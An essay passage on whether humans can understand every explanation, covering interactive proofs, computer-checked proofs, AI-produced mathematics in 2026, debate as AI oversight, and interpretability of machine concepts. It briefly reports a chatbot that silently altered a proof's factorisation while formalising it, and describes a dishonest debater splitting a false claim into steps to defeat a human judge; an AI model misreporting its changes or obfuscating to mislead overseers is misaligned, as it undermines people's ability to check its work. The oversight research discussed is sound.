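The first step follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Any program that eventually stops uses only a finite amount of memory, so all a person needs to run it is enough paper. This answers an objection from a contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no person has.

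The second step is true in principle, but it ignores how long the work would take. Suppose a superior mind's thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, which on some rough estimates is what a human brain performs in a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a person who did one operation per second without sleeping would need about 32 million years. Deutsch would reply that technology can solve the problem of speed, and a fast computer can do 10¹⁵ operations in seconds. But then the computer would be running the program instead of the person.

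Many philosophers reject the third step. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker might have written. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

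If Searle is right, running the program produces no understanding. If his critics are right, running it may produce understanding in the system of person, rules and paper, but the person still understands nothing. So even if thinking is computation, Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth step of his argument.

A nine-year-old could follow the rules too. Instructions for a universal computer can be as simple as "if you see a 1, write a 0 and move one square to the right". If following them were enough to make every explanation intelligible, Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine could understand everything. The chess child could run a chess program on paper and find out whether the mate would still work with a pawn on a different square, but would have no idea why the answer was right. In the LessWrong discussion, one contributor says he could have learned the symbol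 manipulations of logic in kindergarten, but would have had "no idea why he'd be doing any of it".

### What Deutsch and his defenders can reply

Deutsch distinguishes following rules from understanding. He uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, which he believes people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He says that computer programs so far have had no idea what they are doing or why. Yet an ordinary laptop is a universal computer in every sense that the first step requires. So by his own account, being able to run any program doesn't make something able to understand any explanation.

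The claim must therefore depend on something special about the way people think. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes universal computers from *universal explainers*, and guesses that humans became universal explainers in a single jump. His 2019 essay supports the view that such a mind has no fixed limits by arguing that nobody could prove in advance which ideas it would never have. But some ideas could still be out of reach even if nobody can say which ones.

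In the same book, Deutsch argues that if some part of reality were explicable only to superhuman minds, believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural. He is right that we shouldn't explain anything by appealing to truths that nobody can understand, because such an appeal could excuse any failure. But prime numbers aren't supernatural just because dogs can't understand them. Deutsch would say that humans differ from dogs because they are universal explainers, but that is what he needs to prove.

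Other defenders emphasize what people can do with their understanding. *Are Human Brains Universal* claims that other minds might be more efficient than ours, but couldn't learn to solve problems that we could never solve. Its author points out that humans can launch rockets and chimpanzees can't, and can't think of anything similarly useful that only a superior mind could do. This is some evidence against a large gap between us and such a mind. However, we may be bad at thinking of such things for the same reason that chimpanzees have never thought of rockets. A difference in efficiency would also matter a great deal in practice if a problem took us 32 million years and another mind one second.

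Differences between people create another difficulty. *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid* argues that pen and paper can overcome the limits of working memory, so a motivated person with enough time could grasp anything. One reader asks whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and why it should suddenly become true at any particular score. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch about the 21 to 24 per cent of American adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's licence. Deutsch replied that some people have such severe brain damage that they would need changes to their "hardware and software" before they could do this.

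A low score on a literacy survey may reflect poor schooling or unfamiliarity with English, so it isn't good evidence of a permanent limit. But Deutsch's reply weakens his claim. If installing a better brain counts as overcoming a limit, almost any limit can be overcome, including a honeybee's. His claim is then about what people could become, whereas Nagel and McGinn were writing about minds like ours as they are now.

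### Limits that tools leave in place

Paper can store any amount of writing, but we can only read a little at a time. It therefore helps most when someone can divide a long explanation into parts small enough to hold in mind and summarize each one briefly. Sfard's number grid worked this way, as do the layers of definitions in modern mathematics. Nobody has shown that every truth has an explanation that people can divide this way. If some truths don't, people could check every line of an explanation and never understand why its conclusion was true, however much paper they had.

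There is even less reason to expect tools to supply missing concepts. Number words greatly extend what people can do with quantities, and scientists developed concepts in quantum mechanics that are far removed from everyday experience. But people could learn each of these new symbols and ideas from something they already understood. The universality claim doesn't show that such a starting point always exists, because someone can run a program by hand without learning any of the concepts another mind would use to describe what the program does.

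Tools, notation and other people help least with truths that can be understood only through an experience. Suppose that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, had a complete program for a brain that was seeing red, and spent 32 million years doing the arithmetic for one second of it. Even if the simulated brain saw red, as some philosophers would say, Mary would have seen only numbers on paper.

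## Checking a claim one cannot understand

Someone who cannot follow an explanation, even with paper and a patient teacher, may still have to decide whether to believe it. A teacher who tells a ten-year-old "you are not ready to understand this" about calculus is telling the truth. A cult leader may say the same thing to a recruit who has noticed that the doctrine makes no sense. Neither the child nor the recruit can tell from the claim itself whether preparation would help.

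In mathematics too, a reader who hasn't studied the subject will probably find true, false and meaningless sentences equally impressive. "Every perfectoid ring is a Tate ring" is true by definition, "every Tate ring is a perfectoid ring" is false, and "every perfectoid ring is a velvet ring" means nothing, because nobody has defined velvet rings.

Such a reader can still ask what would go differently if the claim were nonsense. Several checks are hard for nonsense to pass and don't require the listener to understand the claim:

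- The speaker can make predictions. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and people who knew no mathematics could look for it. Success doesn't prove that a theory is right about everything, since astronomers predicted the positions of planets fairly well for centuries with Ptolemy's false theory.
- The speaker can explain a part. A listener who can't follow a whole proof may manage an easy special case and look for mistakes there. Someone who has only learned the jargon will tend to do badly at this, but so will an honest expert who can't teach.
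- The speaker may have a good track record. A student who once took her teacher's word about negative numbers, and later understood them, has some reason to trust the teacher about complex numbers. She has less reason to trust the teacher about medicine.
- Independent experts may agree. Suppose each expert has a one in ten chance of accepting a piece of nonsense. If three experts judge it separately, the chance that all of them accept it is one in a thousand. If two of them simply trust the third, it is still one in ten.
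- A computer can check a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is the most reliable check, but it works only for claims that somebody can write in a formal language.

### Convinced without learning why

A listener can become almost certain that a claim is true without learning why. A clear example comes from computer science, where an *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots can turn one into the other. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof that two graphs are different.

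For example, one graph might be a hexagon and the other a pair of separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines. They still differ, because you can travel along the lines from any dot of the hexagon to any other, which you can't do with the triangles. In larger graphs the difference may be much harder to spot. Two graphs with 20 dots each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings between their dots, and a verifier who tried them one by one would never finish. (Computers have faster methods, but the verifier here doesn't need them.)

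Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B differ. They proceed as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier renames the dots of that graph at random, redraws it and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from A or B.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and a new shuffle, for 20 rounds in all.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled graph is the same as only one of them, so a capable enough prover will always answer correctly. If A and B are the same, shuffling either one is equally likely to produce any given graph, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin and no prover can do better than guess. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

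That isn't quite the probability that the claim is false, which also depends on how likely the verifier thought the claim was beforehand. A verifier who initially gave it one chance in a thousand should now put the odds at about 1,050 to 1 in its favour. More rounds would quickly reduce the remaining doubt.

But the verifier still doesn't know *how* the graphs differ. The prover supplied only 20 answers, all of which the verifier already knew from flipping the coins. The verifier can't use the answers to convince a friend, who may suspect that the prover and verifier agreed on them beforehand.

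Knut Nordby, the scientist who saw no colours, could have done something similar with two balls that looked identical to him, one red and one green. He could have hidden them behind his back, swapped them or left them as they were, and asked a colleague which he had done. After 20 correct answers, he would have been sure that the balls differed in some way he couldn't see, but he would not have learned what red looks like.

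The verifier must understand what the claim means and why the test works. When the claim uses a concept the verifier lacks, a test can at least help to separate depth from nonsense. Suppose that two aliens who can't communicate each sort 20 objects by whether Hofweber's invented alien predicate "wallereanesfsa" applies. If the word meant nothing and each alien guessed at random, they would agree on all 20 objects about once in a million attempts. If they do agree, they are responding to something, though it may only be the objects' weight.

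Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a prover can use an interactive proof to convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have had proofs that nobody can read in full since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and argued that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to work through the list and show that a map containing any of these arrangements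 could need five colours only if a smaller map did too. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

Some mathematicians worried about errors in the program and in the long part of the argument that people had checked by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. This left very little doubt about the theorem.

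Thurston thought the controversy over the four color theorem reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why it was true more than doubt that it was. Gonthier's check couldn't give them that understanding. A reader can follow the proof's strategy, but the only reason available for the decisive step is that 633 separate calculations came out right.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is a more extreme case. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers a, b and c such that a² + b² = c², for example 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The positive half is easy to check, because they could publish a colouring that works. For the negative half they had to rule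 out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. A computer program did this in about two days on 800 processors, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it.

Other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. Every step is trivial, so in Hofweber's terms the proof is only *de facto* beyond us, like the list of distances between grains of sand. But there is no answer to the natural mathematical question of why the colouring breaks down at 7,825 and not at some other number. The proof also gives no indication of what would happen with three colours.

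There may be no better explanation than the full list of cases. The breakdown at 7,825 could be a coincidence produced by thousands of overlapping triples, in which case nobody is missing an insight. A mind with a much larger memory might take in the whole list at once, as a good chess player takes in a short combination, but it would be considering the same cases.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

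Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is tiny by comparison, and a person wrote it, yet most experts who have tried to confirm it have failed. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the whole numbers a, b and c have no common factor. It relates c to r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30. For 1 + 8 = 9, they are 2 and 3, so r is only 6, which is less than c. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much bigger than r. More exactly, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have c greater than r raised to that exponent.

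Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted his proof in 2012 in four papers that introduce his inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit described the difficulty of reading them in a 2017 blog post, *Latest on abc*. The statement of one central theorem fills five and a half pages, and its proof essentially refers the reader back to the definitions. Mochizuki's colleague Go Yamashita wrote a 400-page version in which the entire proof of this theorem is "Theorem follows from the definitions." The definitions have so many layers that a reader must work through hundreds of pages to check whether it does. A few people close to Mochizuki said they understood the proof, but they had little success explaining it to others.

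In 2018 Scholze, who introduced perfectoid spaces, and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it had a serious gap at Corollary 3.12, an inequality from which the conjecture is supposed to follow. Mochizuki derives the inequality by comparing sizes measured on several copies of the number line, each with its own scale. Scholze and Stix argued that the inequality becomes empty if you convert between the scales consistently, much as a traveller gains nothing by changing money through several currencies at consistent rates. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when it has to keep them distinct.

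In 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that a journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki would publish the papers, and it did in 2021. Woit's post about the announcement, also called *Latest on abc*, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment had not changed. Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof, thought that opinion in the field had hardly changed since 2018. In 2024 another mathematician, Kirti Joshi, claimed to have repaired the argument, but both Scholze and Mochizuki rejected his version. Mochizuki has since spoken in favour of formalising his theory in Lean. No completed check seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the proof is published but not generally accepted.

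Mochizuki's defenders say that the critics haven't put in the years of study the theory needs, but they would say this whether the theory was deep or mistaken. His track record counts in his favour, since he solved a major problem in a neighbouring subject in the 1990s. The other checks mostly count against him, because the partial explanations haven't worked and the experts who agree with him are largely people he taught or works with. By comparison, perfectoid spaces date from the same year as his theory and are also hard to learn, but within a few years mathematicians around the world were lecturing on them and using them in their own proofs.

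According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, in 2020 Scholze asked mathematicians who use Lean to check one of his proofs because nobody but him knew the area well enough to vouch for it. About half a year later, they had confirmed the part that worried him.

### Mathematics written by AI

In 2026 mathematicians began to receive more proofs than they could check or understand. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, arranged in 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

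Mathematicians could often see at once why a result mattered. One manuscript proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich as writing that a human who proved this weaker version would get "an instant Fields Medal". He could judge the result's importance so quickly because he already understood all the concepts in its statement.

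The proofs took longer to check. Kevin Buzzard went through thirty number theory manuscripts, found only seven relevant and noticed that just one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected the field to need time to accept the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thought most would turn out to be right or fixable but some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports these reactions.

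Bad writing probably explains much of this. When an OpenAI model solved a different problem, about whether all groups have a property called soficity, the mathematician Andreas Thom called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". Thom was well placed to follow it because the key step combined ideas from two earlier papers, one of which he had co-written. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes the model's success to patience in assembling existing pieces. So an AI system can produce a proof that no human had found but that a human with the right expertise can understand.

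A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the explanation beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example. They wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, using the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0. They then asked a chatbot to translate the argument into Lean. The chatbot used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a student who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would learn the wrong factorisation.

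Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That is good news for the theorem, but it means people have been studying an explanation that no computer has checked.

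Outsiders sometimes have even less to go on. In late October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else could judge the claim only by OpenAI's track record, which by then included three withdrawn manuscripts as well as the formally verified results.

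Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written by hand, rather than as an ordinary paper. A person reading eight hours a day at five seconds a line would need about eight years to finish it.

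Within two days, several independent programs had accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Reviewers also confirmed that the theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's mathematical library. People had to read and understand that definition, but not the proof's 17 million lines.

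People who rely on a proof checker also have to trust it. A bug in Lean briefly let through a false "disproof" of another conjecture in the summer of 2026, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). This is why using several checkers matters. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This makes the versions a fairly good example of independent experts.

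Alpöge is in something like the position of the verifier in the graph example. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted in his announcement to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later wrote that the code was full of garbage and that he couldn't have produced anything readable. But he also expected that much of it would prove unnecessary and that someone could simplify the argument considerably. Unlike the graph verifier, he and his colleagues have access to the whole proof, and Michael Rubinstein had circulated a draft explanation of its methods by 22 November.

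Mathematicians also have a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. According to Understanding AI, they were still working through it in late November, so they couldn't yet trust it, even though a person had written it for them to understand. At that point they could trust the other proof but didn't yet understand it.

They hope to get more from either than the answer, which nearly all of them had expected for decades. Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. Woit complains in *Slopocalypse*, a post about the October release, that solving open problems earns mathematicians credit only as a proxy for new understanding. Solutions used to come with understanding because a person who solved a hard problem nearly always understood the solution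 and could teach it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Most claims an AI system might make aren't theorems, so Lean can't check them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue about such a claim in front of a human judge, who may be able to assess the one step they end up disputing even if the whole argument is too long. In an idealised model, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also cites experiments in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reduces this problem by having one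 debater assign probabilities to the other's subclaims, but the method is guaranteed to establish true answers only for "stable" problems, roughly those whose answers don't depend on tiny errors in these probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a simpler procedure that works for exactly the same class of problems. The newest theoretical work, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), argues that research on human supervision of very powerful systems should centre on learning, though it grants that the PSPACE result makes it tempting to think such supervision is possible. All of these methods need a judge who can understand the last disputed step, and if that step uses a concept the judge can't acquire, the judge can only guess which debater is right.

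## Whether AI systems hold concepts people cannot be taught

Judging a debate between AI systems would be much harder if the systems had concepts that people can't learn. They probably have some that people lack today. That alone would not be alarming, because mathematicians also have many concepts that most people lack, and people can learn some of those if they try. The harder question is whether AI systems have any concepts that people could not learn, however well somebody taught them.

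### Shared, missing and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the question using sets. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it.) Let M be the set of concepts that a machine understands and H the set that the person studying it understands. With effort or a good explanation, the person may come to understand some of the concepts that are in M but not in H. *Alien concepts* are the ones that no explanation could make understandable to humans and that also affect what the machine computes.

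Shea used "concept" for an element of conscious thought. Here it means something inside a neural network that stands for a property, and researchers can look for one without assuming that the network is conscious. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For example, a pattern of activity in a network that sorts film reviews might stand for "favourable". First, an observer should be able to tell from the pattern whether a review is favourable. Second, deleting the pattern should make the network worse at sorting reviews. Third, copying the pattern from a favourable review into the processing of an unfavourable one should make the network treat the unfavourable review as favourable. None of these criteria requires the observer to understand what the pattern stands for, so researchers could in principle establish that a network has a concept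 before they know what it is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms and as fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. But a concept may be untranslatable and still learnable. If Carey is right about how children learn to count, nobody can translate "seven" into the concepts a three-year-old has, but the child can still learn it. A machine concept that can't be translated into present human concepts would be alien only if people also couldn't learn it.

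### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a more general version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. In its weak form, people can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to others to define. Until someone does, a defender could answer any counterexample by saying the system belongs to a higher class.

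They acknowledge that they don't argue that the principle is true. They argue instead that interpretability research needs it, since researchers can't explain networks to people if most of what the networks compute is incomprehensible. That makes the principle worth investigating, but it isn't evidence for it. They also compare the principle to Deutsch's universality claim, and it shares that claim's main difficulty, that being able to simulate another mind doesn't amount to understanding it.

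One reason for optimism that people could learn an AI system's concepts is that capable systems may tend to learn the same concepts because they learn from the same world. A network that predicts new cases well must have picked up some real structure, or its success would be an extraordinary coincidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of overlap in one case. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet the paper reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

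However, a network can pick up real structure that people can't understand. Nagel and McGinn never doubted that the truths beyond us were real. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that human and machine concepts will converge by themselves. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen as machines surpass them.

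Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate the claim that humans and machines *will* learn the same concepts from the weaker claim that humans *can* learn whatever concepts machines have, which is all that optimism requires. A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 illustrates how people might learn a machine's concepts. They trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and found that it treated the numbers as angles. To add 100 and 20 this way, you turn 100/113 of the way round a circle and then another 20/113. You end up 7/113 past a full turn, so the remainder is 7. The network did something like this on several circles at once. Nobody had told it to use circles, and its method was far from obvious in its raw numbers, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it.

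A 2019 study of image recognition by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues is less encouraging. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They then labelled the altered dog as a cat, did the same with thousands of other pictures, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network could recognise cats in unaltered photographs much better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with real cats and that networks rely on. People don't see these patterns, and perhaps never will with the naked eye, but they can't see ultraviolet light either and still have a good theory of it. The study shows that networks use information that human perception misses, but it doesn't show that no human could understand that information.

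### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

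The researchers began by comparing how AlphaZero represents positions from its own games with how it represents positions from grandmasters' games. Each position produces a long list of numbers at every layer of the network. The researchers counted how many independent directions these lists covered, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the grandmasters' games did. The board positions from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied by the same measure, so variety in the positions didn't explain the difference. The result suggested that those layers were a good place to look for concepts missing from the grandmasters' games.

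Before moving, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and chooses one. To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the chosen line with lines it had explored and rated clearly worse. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, written as a list of weights, and looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step. They also sought to use as few weights as possible, to limit irrelevant information.

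Suppose, for example, that a layer had only three numbers. At some step they are (5, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 9) in a worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they separate the two lines using only the first number. If the same weights also separate the lines at the other steps, they are a candidate for the concept behind the plan. (A real layer has many more numbers, and the plan may instead aim to keep some score low.)

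Most candidates found this way are probably accidents, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a student network that lacked the concept on positions illustrating it, and kept the concept only if this helped the student play such positions better. They compared the results with those of training on random positions. To test novelty, they checked that the concept contained information present in the representations of AlphaZero's games and missing from those of human games, and kept it only if it did.

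In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) report that the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates therefore passed both filters.

In one position illustrating a surviving concept, White has a strong attack against the black king. Most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece on that side of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and begins to regroup on the other side. By AlphaZero's evaluation, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it seems wrong because it eases the pressure and gives Black time to prepare. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

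The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title of some kind. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The sample was only four people, and if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. The lesson may also have taught them something other than the concepts. A grandmaster who notices that AlphaZero keeps rejecting the natural attacking move could start looking for quiet moves and score better without learning any particular concept. The researchers could have checked this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in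 randomly chosen positions. They made a similar comparison for the student network, but the 2023 version describes none for people.

The test of novelty is also limited, because it shows only that a pattern is missing from human games, as AlphaZero represents them, and people don't play everything they understand. A grandmaster may have the idea of regrouping on the far side of the board and rarely use it because it looks too slow. Schut and colleagues suggest that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against the usual human principles. If so, the grandmasters already had the parts and were learning a new combination. The chess child could never do that, but the grandmasters' success is little evidence of whether people can acquire a concept whose parts they lack.

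Above all, the study could hardly have found an alien concept. The researchers wanted to teach people something, so they sensibly discarded whatever they couldn't teach to a second network. Most of what they discarded was probably noise, but a real concept that is hard to convey through examples would have been discarded too, and the procedure could not have distinguished it from noise. They also define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and choose to demonstrate this by transferring it to another agent, so something that no other agent could learn would not count as a concept.

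A concept that networks can learn and people can't might still have passed the teachability test, because the student in that test was also a network. The grandmasters would then have failed to learn it, but nobody could have said whether the concept was beyond people or the grandmasters had seen too few example positions. The choice of students also matters. Schut and colleagues picked champions because AlphaZero's knowledge might lie within what Vygotsky called their zone of proximal development. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, but that would not show that the concepts were beyond human beings.

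### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, because AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and language models need new words for concepts that one has and the other lacks. They point out that chess players discuss games with words such as "fork" and "pin", and would need much longer descriptions without them. They also think a new word helps keep researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". What the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways that the familiar name makes easy to overlook.

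The title of their paper is stronger than its argument. They consider the objection that a longer description using existing words can always replace a new word, and reply that this may well be possible for any concept but would be cumbersome. So they claim that new words are needed for convenient communication, not that English can't express what machines represent. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, which Hofweber's invented alien word "wallereanesfsa" also showed.

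Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary without changing anything else in the model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust the new word's list until prompts that contain it produce the responses they want. In one experiment they tried to capture what Google's model Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and the lowest-rated. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave an effusive one in rich language, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused. Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's own ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the first and 3.2 for the second. The difference is small, but the experiment did teach people that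 Gemma tends to rate refusals very low.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went on to ask whether a model can explain what such a word means. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, using 700 questions, and asked Gemma to describe each word, though it had never been given a description of any of them. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect on answers to 100 other questions.

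The scores below show how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent). For instance, Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences and the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 per cent means about two sentences.

| What the new word stood for | New word | Gemma's description of it | Best one-word synonym Gemma gave |
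|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the descriptions worked about as well as the words themselves. The exception was the word that made Gemma say "like" all the time. The word had its full effect, but Gemma's description of it had only a third of that effect. Yet using "like" a lot is an easy idea to explain. So when a model can't put one of its representations into words, it may just be bad at describing itself.

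The researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" this way, so it is surprising that two models do, though both come from Google and may have learned from similar data. But the concept is just brevity, which people already understand, and they can learn the word's unfamiliar connection to it from an explanation like this one.

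Nearly all of these words stood for concepts that people chose in advance, so the experiments show that models can describe human concepts under a new name. One other word came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained it on answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability, without deciding beforehand what those answers had in common. Using the word produced more such answers, whereas giving Gemma a few examples generally failed. A person can use this word without knowing what makes Gemini assign an answer a higher probability. If AI systems do have alien concepts, words like this might let people use those concepts without being able to reason with them.

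### Yampolskiy's argument about complete explanations

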